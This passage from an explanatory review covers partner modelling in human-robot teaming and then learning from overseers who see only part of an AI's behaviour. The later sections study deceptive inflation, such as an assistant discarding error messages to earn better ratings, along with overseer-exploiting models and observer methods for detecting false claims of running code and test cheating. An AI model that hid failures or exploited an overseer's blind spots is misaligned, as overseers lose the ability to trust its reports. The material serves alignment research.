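Model A matches these frequencies exactly. Model B matches them for a partner who wants glasses, but wrongly predicts that a partner who wants plates will go straight ahead two thirds of the time. With either model, the robot can identify the goal from a step left or right. When the partner goes straight ahead, a robot that starts at 50% for each goal stays there with model A and moves to 67% for plates with model B. The partner wants plates in two of the three dinners where this happens, so model B gives the true goals more probability overall, even though it predicts the partner's steps less accurately.

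Model B performs better than Model A only because two errors cancel out. The robot starts with even odds although its partner wants plates twice as often as the alternative, and B's error happens to work in the opposite direction. With the right starting odds, A would do better. Developers who test a partner model only on its predictions could easily miss this kind of interaction between errors.

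### Noticing that no candidate fits

The robot can also watch for signs that its model is failing. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, do this by treating $\beta$ in the Boltzmann rule as the robot's confidence in its own model, instead of the person's reliability. They update it after every action:

$$b_{t+1}(\beta) \propto P(a_t \mid s_t; \beta)\,b_t(\beta)$$

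Suppose the robot thinks its partner is going left for glasses, and considers $\beta = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ equally likely. If $\beta = 0$, the robot's model is useless for predicting the partner's steps. The robot initially gives a step left a probability of 0.69. When the partner steps right instead, the probability of $\beta = 0$ rises to 0.81, and the probability of a step left falls to 0.57. After another step right, it falls to 0.52, and the robot then leaves room on both sides.

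Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and simulated a small drone flying past them. When the drone's model was complete, tracking its confidence made little difference. When people walked around a coffee spill that the drone didn't know about, the drone that tracked its confidence kept further away from them and arrived sooner than drones with fixed high or low confidence. When people headed for a destination that wasn't on the drone's list, the confidence-tracking drone was several seconds faster than the others and about as safe. The recorded walkers couldn't react to the drone, so the test leaves out people who step aside or stop to stare. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) takes up the same approach with a focus on speed.

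A robot with low confidence in its predictions about a person can become too cautious. If it thinks its partner could go anywhere, it has to avoid every place the partner might reach, and in a narrow kitchen it may not be able to move at all. Low confidence also doesn't show the robot what is wrong with its assumptions.

A robot choosing what to fetch can add "none of these" to its list of goals. The developer must decide how someone with an unlisted goal would behave, and the simplest guess is that every action is equally likely. Suppose the partner is looking for candles and alternates between left and right. A robot that considers only plates and glasses goes back to assigning 50% to each after every pair of steps, although neither is correct. A robot that also considers "none of these", and starts by giving it 10%, raises that to 21% after two steps, 39% after four and 60% after six.

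The extra option slows the robot down when the list is complete. After one step to the left, the probability of glasses would be 0.79 instead of 0.88, which is still enough for the robot to help under the earlier penalties. If "none of these" started at 20%, the probability of glasses would be only 0.70 and the robot would wait. Once the robot settles on "none of these", it still has nothing to fetch, so it has to ask an open question, the kind that people found more distracting in Mannem and colleagues' study.

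The simplest defence is to stop helping as soon as the partner does something that no candidate explains well. The developer then has to choose how poorly explained an action must be before the robot stops. A partner who wants glasses and has a $\beta$ of 1 steps the wrong way 12% of the time, so a robot that stops after one odd step will often stop needlessly. Two wrong steps in a row happen by chance only 1.4% of the time, but a robot that waits for the second may have been getting in the way for two steps before it stops.

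None of these checks would detect the error about the moved plates. A partner who doesn't know the plates were moved walks steadily left, as someone who wants glasses would, so the robot becomes more confident in its model. To catch this kind of error, the robot needs the false belief on its list from the start, and each yes-or-no belief it adds doubles the number of candidates. The robot could also tell the partner that the plates are now on the right. The penalty for doing so is 0.3, which is less than the expected penalty from a one-in-three chance of bringing the wrong thing.

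## Does modelling the partner make the team perform better?

A wrong model of its partner can make a robot less useful than no model, so the value of a model depends on what the robot would do without one. At the table, the robot could keep probabilities for what its partner wants and believes, and use them to plan. It could instead follow a policy trained with many simulated partners. Such a policy has learned that fetching glasses tends to work when someone is carrying plates, but it doesn't represent why. Or the robot could react to what it sees and fetch whatever its partner isn't fetching.

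Training a policy still requires modelling people, because someone has to build the simulated partners it trains with. This modelling happens before the robot meets its partner instead of while they work together.

### A rescue robot with and without a planner

*Plan or not* (2014) describes an early experiment on remote teaming with incomplete task information. Each of 19 participants spent 20 minutes working with a simulated humanoid robot in a damaged office building. The pair had to report the number of casualties in as many of 16 rooms as possible. After one minute, the participant learned which doors might be blocked, but the robot could find out only by pushing them. Participants also had puzzles to solve, so they couldn't watch the robot all the time.

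Some participants had a robot with a planner and the rest had one without. Both robots listed the actions they could take next. The robot with a planner also highlighted the action it would choose and took it if the participant didn't respond within 10 seconds, while the other robot kept waiting.

Teams with the planning robot covered more rooms, and participants had more time for the puzzles. Teams without a planner did no better than the planning robot working alone, even though the human on those teams knew about the doors. Participants liked and trusted the planning robot more but did not report a lower mental workload.

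The robot had no model of the participant, so the study can't show whether such a model helps. It shows how much a robot can gain from planning well and accepting corrections, and a fair test of a partner model has to use a baseline robot that can already do both. The comparison also can't separate the effect of planning from that of initiative, because only the planning robot acted without an order.

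### Training with an imitation of people

An agent can learn a two-player game through *self-play*, practising with copies of itself. This works well in competitive games, where an opponent's mistakes help the agent. In an example from *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019), an agent expects 3 points against a perfect opponent and gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In the matching cooperative game, the agent expects 8 points with a perfect partner and gets 1 when the partner makes a mistake.

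Carroll and colleagues studied the problem in a simplified version of *Overcooked*. Two players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and deliver it on a plate for 20 points. The researchers used five kitchen layouts and had 12 to 17 recorded games between people for each. They split the recordings in half and trained a network on each half to imitate the players. The agent practiced with one network as its partner and was tested with the other standing in for a person.

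Agents trained by self-play did very well with copies of themselves and much worse with the stand-in. In one kitchen, they had learned to use only the top pot, so they waited beside it while their partner filled the bottom one. Agents trained with the imitation network used whichever pot suited the situation, and earned more points.

The planner needed a much more accurate model of its partner than the trained agent did. On the two layouts where planning was feasible, a planner with an exact copy of the stand-in did far better than one that assumed an optimal partner. But when the planner used the other imitation network, it often got stuck in a loop and earned little or no reward. This was partly due to a shortcut: the planner and its partner each always chose the same action in a given situation, so nothing broke the loop. The trained agent still coped, though it had learned from the same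 imperfect network.

The advantage was smaller with 60 real players. Agents trained with the imitation network scored higher on three layouts and about the same as the better alternative on the other two. Overall, they scored significantly more than self-play agents (p = 0.01), but Carroll and colleagues had left out 41 games, including many in which people seemed to be testing the agent instead of cooperating. With the uncooperative games included, the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). People can also adapt to an inflexible agent, for example by keeping out of its way, which the stand-in couldn't do.

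The result doesn't prove that the practice partner has to resemble a person. The imitation network behaved less predictably than a self-play agent, so it may have helped just by exposing the agent to more situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely but couldn't rule it out.

### Practising with many partners

If variety is what matters, developers could generate it without recording anyone. In 2021, Strouse and colleagues proposed a way to do this called *fictitious co-play*. Developers train several pairs of agents separately, so that each pair can settle on its own way of dividing the work. They keep the finished agents, along with earlier versions that stand in for less skilled partners. A new agent then practises with partners drawn at random from this pool. If the agent remembers the game so far, it can learn to adjust to its current partner.

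Every agent in the pool tries to get the highest score, but real people may have other preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) describes a kitchen where the tomatoes are far away, so all the agents in the pool learned to make onion soup. When a partner started a tomato soup, the agent trained with this pool added onions and ruined it.

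Yu and colleagues therefore give each simulated partner a hidden reward of its own:

$$R_w(s, a_1, a_2) = w \cdot \phi(s, a_1, a_2)$$

Here $\phi$ records events such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup, and the weights $w$ set how much the partner cares about each. A partner with a high weight on tomatoes will fetch them even when this loses the team points. The method draws many sets of weights at random, trains a partner for each, removes near-duplicates and adds the rest to the pool.

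The method uses no human data. Yu and colleagues report that it scored higher than earlier methods when paired with imitation models, scripted partners and real people, and that the people rated it the most helpful. The researchers also prove that any fixed strategy can result from some hidden reward, but the proof doesn't cover people who change their strategy in response to the agent. Developers also have to choose which events the rewards can depend on, so the pool will lack any preference that depends on something else.

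A pool also contains a limited number of partners. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents GAMMA, a method that trains a generative model to summarize a player's behaviour in 16 numbers and reproduce the behaviour from them. New numbers produce new partners, some of which blend styles from the training data, and the agent practises with a different partner in each game. Developers can make these partners more like people by summarizing some human games, averaging the results and choosing new numbers close to the average. They also adjust the generative model using the human games.

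Liang and colleagues trained the generative model on 100,000 simulated games for each pool, but they had far less human data. There were 15 recordings of about 1,200 time steps each for the Counter Circuit layout, and 38 of about 400 steps each for Multi-strategy Counter, which adds tomatoes and a second kind of soup.

They then had 80 people play 60-second games with the trained agents. The table gives the average team scores for some of these agents. "Maximum entropy" is a version of fictitious co-play that rewards variety in the pool.

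| What the agent practised with | Human data | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play pool | No | 26.2 | 34.4 |
| GAMMA, from that pool | No | 57.9 | 65.4 |
| Maximum entropy pool | No | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| GAMMA, from that pool | No | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| Imitation of people | Yes | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| GAMMA, from the maximum entropy pool and people | Yes | 91.1 | 93.1 |

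GAMMA without human data scored about as well on the harder layout as an agent trained with a model that imitates people. This suggests that varied practice can replace human recordings to a large extent, which makes Carroll and colleagues' alternative explanation more plausible. But the pool of practice partners has to contain the right kind of variety. Another pool had no partners who used tomatoes, so GAMMA couldn't generate any, and the agent trained this way scored only 34.7 on Multi-strategy Counter.

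The version of GAMMA that used both sources had the highest scores. Liang and colleagues report improvements of 60% and 43% over the best earlier methods, but their own scores show improvements of only 20% and 9%. On Multi-strategy Counter, this version's lead over the agent trained with a simple imitation of people was not significant (p = 0.43). The older, imitation-based method may be good enough for a developer who can record 38 short games.

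Practising with random partners also wastes time on those the agent already works well with. GOAT, from Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, adds an adversary that looks for partners the agent handles badly. If the adversary simply tried to lower the team's score, it would choose useless partners, and in one test it found a partner who stood in a corner. It instead looks for high *regret*:

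$$\text{Regret} = V(\pi_P, \pi_P) - V(\pi_P, \pi_C)$$

The first term is the score that partner $\pi_P$ gets with a copy of itself, and the second is its score with the agent $\pi_C$. A partner who would score 80 with a copy and 50 with the agent has a regret of 30. A partner who stands still would score 0 with a copy, so if the agent can score 40 alone, the regret is −40 and the adversary chooses a different partner. The adversary can only choose the numbers that go into a fixed generative model, so it cannot create partners who deliberately sabotage the game.

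In a study with 40 people, GOAT scored 38% higher on Multi-strategy Counter than the previous best method, GAMMA trained on a maximum entropy pool. The two did not differ significantly on Counter Circuit. GOAT uses no human recordings, but Chaudhary and colleagues did not compare it with the version of GAMMA that does, so it isn't clear whether a few human games would still help.

### Seeing, sharing and predicting

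Unlike these experiments, *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, 2026) separates knowing what a partner is doing from predicting what they will do next. It uses 1,000 household tasks from PARTNR, a benchmark for human-robot collaboration (Chang and colleagues, 2025). In each task, one planner controlled a robot and another, using the same language model, controlled a simulated human. The robot and the simulated human had to find objects and put them in the right places without talking to each other, and only the simulated human could clean things, fill them or switch them on.

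Szlatincsán and colleagues switched three features on and off:

- When the two were in the same room, each planner could receive a description of what its partner was visibly doing, such as picking up an apple. It also received the positions of objects the partner could see at that moment.
- When they were in the same room, the two could pool everything they had learned about objects so far. The planners weren't told which information came from the partner.
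- Before choosing its own action, each planner could be required to name its partner's next action.

This makes eight combinations, and they tested each with four language models. The table shows results for the model with the highest success rate, DeepSeek V3.2, and the one with the lowest, Llama-3.1-8B. Wasted effort is the number of unnecessary rearrangements as a share of all actions. All columns except the last are for planners that did not have to predict.

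| Model | Information about partner | Wasted effort | Steps | Success | Success with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | None | 38.2% | 3,857 | 82.3% | 75.2% |
| DeepSeek | Shared objects | 34.8% | 2,951 | 82.2% | 75.6% |
| DeepSeek | Visible activity | 28.1% | 3,112 | 83.6% | 78.4% |
| DeepSeek | Both | 27.5% | 2,794 | 82.4% | 80.0% |
| Llama 8B | None | 62.3% | 4,214 | 60.9% | 55.0% |
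| Llama 8B | Shared objects | 69.6% | 4,914 | 54.3% | 56.2% |
| Llama 8B | Visible activity | 58.5% | 4,022 | 58.8% | 56.6% |
| Llama 8B | Both | 58.5% | 3,781 | 62.3% | 57.2% |

Seeing the partner's activity reduced wasted effort by 3 to 11 percentage points for all four models. Sharing object knowledge mostly saved time, cutting steps by 23% for DeepSeek and 25% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite with almost no change in success.

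With Llama 8B as the planner, shared object knowledge made the team perform worse unless the planner also had information about what its partner was doing. Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that the planner repeated work because its information showed that objects had moved, but not that its partner had moved them. They did not test this explanation directly. If it is right, labelling shared information with its source would be an easy fix.

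Requiring a prediction lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 comparisons, by 2.1 to 7.1 points. Each combination was run only once, so chance could explain a difference of a few points in any one comparison, but it probably doesn't explain such a consistent pattern.

The predictions were poor. Some seemed correct only because the planner had named what its partner was already doing. When Szlatincsán and colleagues counted only the partner's next action, the best planner got even the type of action right only about 35% of the time. In a separate test with the two Llama models, both planners had complete knowledge of the house, and the best figure was still below 46%. A planner that wrongly expects its partner to deal with a cup may leave the cup where it is. Planners wasted less effort in 11 of the 16 comparisons when they had to predict, which suggests that they were holding back more than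 getting in each other's way.

This is evidence against making a planner act on a single guess, but not against having it keep probabilities for several. With the penalties for mistakes and waiting given earlier, a robot whose best guess was right only 46% of the time would wait, and CLIPS would look for an action that suits several goals. Prediction also came with a longer prompt and a description of the partner's tools, and either may have caused some of the drop.

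Accurate knowledge of a partner's plans may still help. Szlatincsán and colleagues report that Chang and colleagues found a team can be more efficient when the planner controls both agents and so has access to both their intentions.

A real home would be harder. The simulator gave each planner the exact positions of the objects in view and a correct description of its partner's activity, and it carried out the planners' actions with ready-made routines. A real robot would have to recognize from a camera image that someone is picking up an apple. The simulated human also ran on the same language model as the robot, so it was probably easier to predict than a person.

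The team's average also doesn't show how the robot and the simulated human divided the work. The robot usually finished first and left the human to work alone, although the human spent less time alone when the robot had information about its partner. A real person might be unhappy with a robot that stops while they are still working, even if it has done more than half of the jobs.

### Language models with real partners

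An agent can talk about its partner without modelling them well. Shaji, Hassan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative Models as Interactive Emergent Representations of Human-Like Collaborative Behavior*, had language models and people match coloured boxes together in a simple game. Neither could finish alone because each started with only one of the tools needed. Other language models then searched the records for five signs that an agent had a mental model of its collaborator, such as taking their perspective or asking for clarification. All five appeared without special training, and people generally enjoyed the collaboration, though they wanted faster responses.

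Frequent mentions of the partner may not indicate better teamwork. In Szlatincsán and colleagues' experiment, planners that mentioned their partner more often without being asked also succeeded more often. But when planners had to make predictions about their partner, the share of planning steps that mentioned the partner rose from 10–53% to 55–100%, and success fell. To show that a partner model helps, an experiment has to change what the agent knows or infers about its partner and measure the effect on task performance.

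### When a partner model pays

For a fixed task that developers can simulate, the best evidence from tests with real people supports practice with varied partners. This practice requires a lot of computing. GAMMA's agents practised for at least 100 million time steps on each layout, which a household robot can't do for every new job. An explicit estimate, such as CE-CM's list of what a partner can do, can carry over to a new task without retraining.

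An explicit model of the partner should also be more useful when the partner's behaviour is misleading. For example, the partner may walk left because they don't know that the plates have moved. A robot that only reacts to their movement would not recognise the mistake. A policy trained with partners who always knew where everything was would not have learned to treat this case differently. The scores with real players in *Overcooked* don't measure this advantage, because both players could see the whole kitchen.

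The most useful missing experiment would give the same people three robots with equal physical skills: one that keeps probabilities for the people's goals and beliefs, one that has practised with varied partners, and one that only reacts to what it sees. Liang and colleagues took a first step in simulation by giving an agent an explicit estimate of its partner's 16 numbers. The agent learned faster and reached a higher score on Multi-strategy Counter, but got worse as training continued because it relied too heavily on the program that produced the estimates.

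Such an experiment should also last longer than a few short games. Players' scores in Liang and colleagues' study rose with practice, so people were learning while the researchers measured the agents. After a month of dinners, a person might have learned to work around a robot that only reacts, or a robot that models its partner might have learned enough about that person to outperform the reactive one.

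## How can an AI learn from an overseer who sees only part of what it did?

Developers train many AI systems, including chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, partly on people's judgements of their behaviour. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), an overseer compares pairs of behaviours and picks the better one. A learning program then fits a reward function to those choices, and further training changes the system to earn more of that reward. The program usually treats the overseer as Boltzmann-rational, so they are more likely to pick the behaviour with the higher *return*, the total reward they would give it if they knew everything about it. If the overseer does see everything, enough comparisons determine every return up to a constant, which doesn't affect which behaviour is best.

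Overseers often see only part of what an AI does. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recount a case from 2017 in which a simulated robot hand was learning to grasp a ball. Overseers watching on video sometimes believed the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of it. They gave it good marks, so it learned the wrong behaviour.

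Suppose the overseer gives 1 point for grasping a ball and 0 for only holding the hand in front of it. They watch a clip of the hand between the camera and the ball, mistake it for a grasp and give it 1 point. An ordinary learner credits the point to what happened and concludes that being in front of the ball is worth 1. Training on that conclusion produces a hand that hovers between the camera and the ball. If the learner knows that the overseer believed they saw a grasp, it concludes that grasping is worth 1, and training produces a hand that tries to pick the ball up.

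### Looking good and proving it

The host watching the dinner table by camera has a similar problem when they mark the robot down for setting only five plates, without knowing that the sixth is cracked. A robot that learns from this feedback could set out the cracked plate with the crack hidden. It could also stop work to show the plate to the camera, which would correct the host's mistake but let the soup go cold.

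In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) formally defined these two failures. They assume that the overseer forms a belief about what happened from what they observed, and judges the behaviour by its average return under that belief. If RLHF is run as though the overseer saw everything, it learns this apparent return instead of the true one. A system shows *deceptive inflation* if it makes the overseer overestimate its return more than the best possible behaviour would, and gets a higher apparent return. It shows *overjustification* if it makes the overseer underestimate its return less than the best possible behaviour would, but gets a lower true return. Neither definition requires the system to intend anything.

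In their example of deceptive inflation, an assistant installs graphics drivers and then decides whether to install CUDA, a package that needs them. The drivers are worth 1 point. CUDA adds 10 if the installation works and takes away 5 if it fails. The assistant can also discard error messages, and the overseer would take off another point for a failure hidden this way. But the overseer sees only the log. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the overseer thinks it equally likely that the assistant hid a failure and that it never tried the installation.

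With a 50% chance that the installation works, the averages are:

| After installing the drivers, the assistant | True return | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Installs CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs CUDA and discards any error | 3.0 | 4.5 |

An open failure gets −4 (1 − 5). A hidden failure is worth −5, but the overseer gives it −2, halfway between that and the 1 for not trying. RLHF therefore teaches the assistant to discard errors. RLHF would stop teaching this only if the overseer believed that at least five in six silent logs came from hidden failures.

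In the example of overjustification, the assistant has installed Python and can add NumPy, a mathematics package. As before, the installation works half the time. It is worth 5 points if it works and −1 if it fails. Failures always appear in the log, but successes appear only if the assistant asks for detailed logging, which produces pages of text and lowers the overseer's payoff by a point. This overseer is sceptical and, when the log doesn't mention NumPy, thinks there is only a 10% chance that the assistant installed it.

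| After installing Python, the assistant | True extra return | Apparent extra return |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 0 | 0.5 |
| Installs NumPy with normal logging | 2.0 | −0.25 |
| Installs NumPy with detailed logging | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The assistant learns to fill the log with text the overseer doesn't want, because otherwise the overseer won't believe it did the work. More trust doesn't help, because if the overseer thinks a silent log means success 90% of the time, stopping has an apparent return of 4.5 and the assistant learns not to install NumPy at all. With these numbers, no level of trust makes RLHF choose normal logging, because a silent success looks the same as stopping and stopping never risks a visible failure.

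Lang and colleagues proved that these two failures cover every case in which the same behaviour always produces the same observations. If RLHF prefers a behaviour that is worse than the best one, that behaviour has a higher apparent return and a lower true return than the best one, so the gap between its apparent and true return is larger. This gap equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate, so either the overestimate must be higher or the underestimate must be lower.

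The examples are deliberately tiny, and the overseer in them is a formula, but there is some evidence from real people. Lang and Forré cite work by Wen and colleagues (2024) in which language models trained on human feedback misled people who had limited time or expertise to check the models' answers and programs. These people thought the models performed better than they did.

### Correcting for what the overseer saw

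If the learning program knows what the overseer can see and how they interpret it, it can look for rewards that would explain the overseer's feedback in light of what they believed. Lang and colleagues tried this in four versions of the installation examples, using a simulated overseer whose beliefs the program knew exactly. Ordinary RLHF chose the wrong behaviour in all four. The version that accounted for the overseer's beliefs chose the best behaviour in three, though Lang and colleagues attributed one of those successes to luck.

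It failed in the CUDA example above, where the assistant still learned to discard errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant discards errors, so the feedback depends only on the average value of the two kinds of success. Suppose the overseer considers them equally likely. Both are worth 10 points, but the feedback would be the same if success with normal logging were worth 0 and success with errors discarded were worth 20. A program that infers the second pair of values will reward the assistant for discarding errors, even with a perfect model of the overseer.

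This is the same non-identifiability that arises when a robot tries to infer a partner's beliefs and goals together, but here the program is given the beliefs. More feedback of the same kind won't help. Lang and colleagues give a case in which some of the rewards that fit the feedback lead to worse behaviour than ordinary RLHF. But they also prove that when the feedback identifies a single return function, a small enough error in the model of the overseer's beliefs causes only a small error in the result.

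The method also needs a probability for every sequence of events that could explain what the overseer saw, and nobody forms beliefs that detailed about a log with thousands of lines.

### Features instead of full histories

Lang and Forré assume instead that people think in terms of *features*, such as "the hand grasped the ball". Let $\lambda_\omega(\xi)$ be how strongly feature $\omega$ is really present in behaviour $\xi$, and $\epsilon_\omega(o)$ how strongly the overseer believes it is present after observing $o$. If $R_\omega$ is how much they value the feature, then

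$$G(\xi) = \sum_\omega \lambda_\omega(\xi)\,R_\omega \qquad\text{and}\qquad G_O(o) = \sum_\omega \epsilon_\omega(o)\,R_\omega$$

The formulas for the true return $G$ and the feedback $G_O$ contain the same values $R_\omega$, so a learner can work these values out from the feedback and then use them to score what really happened.

For the robot hand, the features are "grasped" and "in front". In the misleading clip, their true strengths are (0, 1), but the overseer believes they are (1, 0) and gives feedback of 1. The second formula then gives $R_{\text{grasped}} = 1$, which is correct, but the learner can't infer $R_{\text{in front}}$ from this clip. If the overseer valued a hand in front of the ball at 5 points, they would still have given the clip 1 point, because they believed they were seeing a grasp instead. The learner could therefore still reward the wrong behaviour.

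The *ambiguity* is everything of this kind that the feedback leaves open. To find it, take every change $\Delta$ to the feature values that would leave all the feedback the same:

$$\sum_\omega \epsilon_\omega(o)\,\Delta_\omega = 0 \quad \text{for every observation } o$$

These change the true return by $\sum_\omega \lambda_\omega(\xi)\,\Delta_\omega$, and the ambiguity is the set of all such changes. Lang and Forré call a model of the overseer's beliefs *complete* if every change in this set is zero for every behaviour.

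One more clip, from a camera at the side, would make the robot-hand model complete. It shows the hand in front of the ball, and the overseer sees that the hand isn't holding it. The believed strengths are now (0, 1) and the feedback is 0, so $R_{\text{in front}} = 0$. The overseer can still misjudge the front view, as long as the learner knows this and the overseer recognizes the problem from another angle.

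Lang and Forré give a similar example with code. An overseer rates four pieces of code and misses a security flaw in one of them. The ratings are consistent with the overseer placing any value on security flaws, including a positive one, so a system that learns from these ratings might start adding flaws. If the overseer also rates a fifth piece of code and notices the flaw in it, the ambiguity disappears.

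A complete model therefore depends more on varied observations than on a faultless overseer. But every feature that could matter has to show up clearly at least some of the time, which is hardest to arrange when an AI system does things no overseer understands. Prior knowledge can fill some gaps. In another of their examples, a learner needs a child's opinion of four stories to work out the values of four features, but only three stories if it knows that two of the features have exactly opposite values.

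### Models that cover the overseer's beliefs

Developers don't have a list of the features that an overseer has in mind, so they can't build an exact model of the overseer's beliefs. Lang and Forré show that a different model is enough if it *covers* the true one, which means that whatever values the overseer puts on their own features, some values for the features in the developers' model give the same true returns and the same feedback. If a covering model is also complete, any values in it that reproduce the feedback give the correct return for every behaviour.

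Suppose the developers' model separates "grasped from the left" and "grasped from the right", but the overseer thinks only of "grasped". The model covers the overseer's, because adding its two features together gives theirs, both for what happened and for what the overseer believed. (In general, it is enough that each of the overseer's features is a weighted sum of the model's features, with the same weights in both cases.)

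The more detailed model needs more evidence, though. If every clip shows a grasp from the left, the feedback doesn't reveal the value of a grasp from the right. The developers can fix this by requiring the two values to be equal. Lang and Forré do the same in a small grid where a hand has to press a button. The overseer watches from one side and can't distinguish some positions. A model that allows a different value for every position is ambiguous, but requiring the same value for positions that are rotations or mirror images of each other makes it complete.

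For more realistic tasks, they suggest building the covering model from a large language model or similar system. Its internal activity when it reads a full record of the behaviour would supply the true features. The believed features would come from a version with the overseer's blind spots, and Lang and Forré propose three ways of getting one:

- Show the model only what the overseer saw. This works if the overseer lacks information but not understanding.
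- Show the model the overseer's observations and instruct it to think about them as a typical human evaluator would.
- Use a copy of the model from earlier in its training, in the hope that it misses what the overseer misses.

The developers would then fit one set of weights to the overseer's feedback, using the believed features, and apply the same weights to the true features. In the simplest case, where the model sees what the overseer saw, this is ordinary RLHF except that the reward program reads only the overseer's view during training and the full record afterwards.

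The paper is theoretical and doesn't test this proposal. Lang and Forré describe imitating the overseer's beliefs as the proposal's most speculative part. A language model told to think like an overseer may write what an overseer would write while its internal activity still reflects what is true. The "believed" features would then be the same as the true features, and the learner would be back to ordinary RLHF.

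### Asking the AI what happened

The overseer could instead ask the AI about the things they couldn't see. In 2021 Christiano and colleagues called the problem of getting truthful answers to such questions *eliciting latent knowledge*. Developers would train a *reporter*, a program with access to the AI's internal state that answers questions about it in ordinary language. The reporter could learn to say what is true according to the AI's information, but it could also learn to say what the overseer would believe.

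Suppose the question is "Is the hand holding the ball?"

| Clip | Truthful reporter | Reporter that predicts the overseer's belief |
|---|---|---|
| The hand is holding the ball | Yes | Yes |
| The hand is far from the ball | No | No |
| The hand is in front of the ball, filmed from the front | No | Yes |

If developers train the reporter only on clips they have labelled correctly, such as the first two, both kinds of reporter answer correctly, so training does not favour the truthful one. If they include the third clip, they will probably label it "yes" by mistake, and training will then favour the reporter that repeats their error. The two reporters give different answers only when the overseer is wrong, and those are the cases where the overseer needs help.

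Lang and colleagues described the problem as unsolved in 2024. They point out that a truthful reporter might remove the need to model the overseer's beliefs, because the overseer could ask about anything that affects their judgement. Developers would instead need to understand what the AI believes and translate its concepts into human ones.

### Why the same model can help or mislead

To interpret the feedback on the robot hand, a learner has to account for the overseer mistaking a hand in front of the ball for a grasp. The same information also lets it get credit for a grasp without making one. Both uses depend on $\epsilon$, the overseer's believed features. The outcome depends on whether the system tries to maximize the true return $G$ or the feedback $G_O$. If it tries to maximize the feedback, a more accurate model of the overseer makes it better at deceiving them.

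An AI can learn to mislead its overseer without an explicit model of them. The assistant in the CUDA example needs only trial and error, because it gets better ratings when it discards error messages. But this teaches it only to hide errors in one kind of log. A system with an explicit model of the overseer could work out which failures would go unnoticed in a task it had never done.

One precaution would be to use the belief model only in the program that learns the reward, not in the system that acts. This may be hard if both are built from the same language model, which could have learned much about people's blind spots from its training text.

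### When the overseer is wrong about the machine

The overseers discussed so far have been wrong about what an AI did. Overseers can also be wrong about how the AI works when they decide what to reward, which is an error in the expected robot model. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) uses ideas from human-aware planning to study this kind of error.

In the main example, a robot can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, and the robot can do nothing further in either. The person wants the safe state but has confused the two switches, so they reward the robot for pressing the wrong one, and it goes to the unsafe state.

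Mechergui and Sreedharan describe what the person wants as a set of *expectations* about how often the robot should visit certain states. Each expectation has the form

$$\sum_{s \in S_e} x^\pi(s) \;\;\mathcal{O}\;\; k$$

where $x^\pi(s)$ is how often policy $\pi$ visits state $s$, with later visits counting for less, and $\mathcal{O}$ is a relation such as "equal to" or "at least". "Never enter the unsafe state" sets the total for that state equal to 0. They don't suggest that people have such numbers in their heads, only that the notation can express most of what people expect.

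A reward function is *human-sufficient* if every policy that the person thinks it could produce would meet their expectations in the world as they understand it. It is *misspecified* if at least one of the robot's optimal policies breaks an expectation in the world as it is. Mechergui and Sreedharan prove that in some cases every human-sufficient reward function is misspecified. In the switches example, any reward that makes sense to the person sends the robot to the wrong state, so any reward that works looks like a mistake to them. This rules out methods that search for one "true" reward function to use in both the person's model and the robot's.

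The problem in this example arises because the person can reward the robot only for pressing a switch. Rewards attach to actions, and the robot can't act once it has reached an end state. If the person could reward it for reaching the safe state, the robot would find the right switch itself. The problem is therefore most likely when people reward the steps they think are needed instead of the result. For example, a person who wants plates on the table might praise the robot for going to the cupboard when the plates are now on the sideboard.

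Even people who reward results can fail to rule out a behavior because they think it is impossible. Mechergui and Sreedharan mention a robot that jumps onto the table, which the person would have ruled out if it had occurred to them.

They propose that the robot look for a policy that meets the person's expectations in the real world, or recognize that no policy can. The robot has to infer those expectations, using the stated reward as evidence. For example, if the person rewards the left switch, and the robot knows the person thinks that switch leads to the safe state, then the person probably wants the safe state. Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithm uses the stated reward to narrow down the possible expectations and asks the person questions about them. They tested it on standard benchmark problems, which are much simpler than the tasks developers give to language models.

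### Training a model to report on itself

Other researchers try to give the overseer more information, so that there is less ignorance to model. Some have trained AI assistants to confess misbehavior, or to be more honest in general. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a method that instead adds an *observer*, which answers questions about the assistant. The observer is a new role within the same language model, so it has access to the computation that produced the assistant's answer. The assistant never sees the questions or the observer's replies.

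The observer first trains on two kinds of question. In one, it reads a user's message and predicts something about the assistant's answer. In the other, it reads an answer the assistant wrote under a hidden instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and explains the behaviour without seeing the instruction. The correct replies come from samples of the assistant's actual behaviour. A later stage rewards the observer for predicting how the assistant would respond to an edited message. Throughout, the researchers also train the assistant to keep behaving as it did before.

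They tested the observer on five kinds of behaviour it hadn't trained on, such as changing an ethical judgement to please the user, falsely claiming to have run code, and cheating on programming tests. The table shows average results on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 means that every case with the behaviour scored higher than every case without it.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
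| Same training, but the assistant reports on itself | 0.877 |
| Assistant trained to be honest in general | 0.864 |
| More capable outside model reads the transcript | 0.828 |
| Program that translates the assistant's internal activity into words | 0.796 |
| Ordinary assistant, asked directly | 0.776 |

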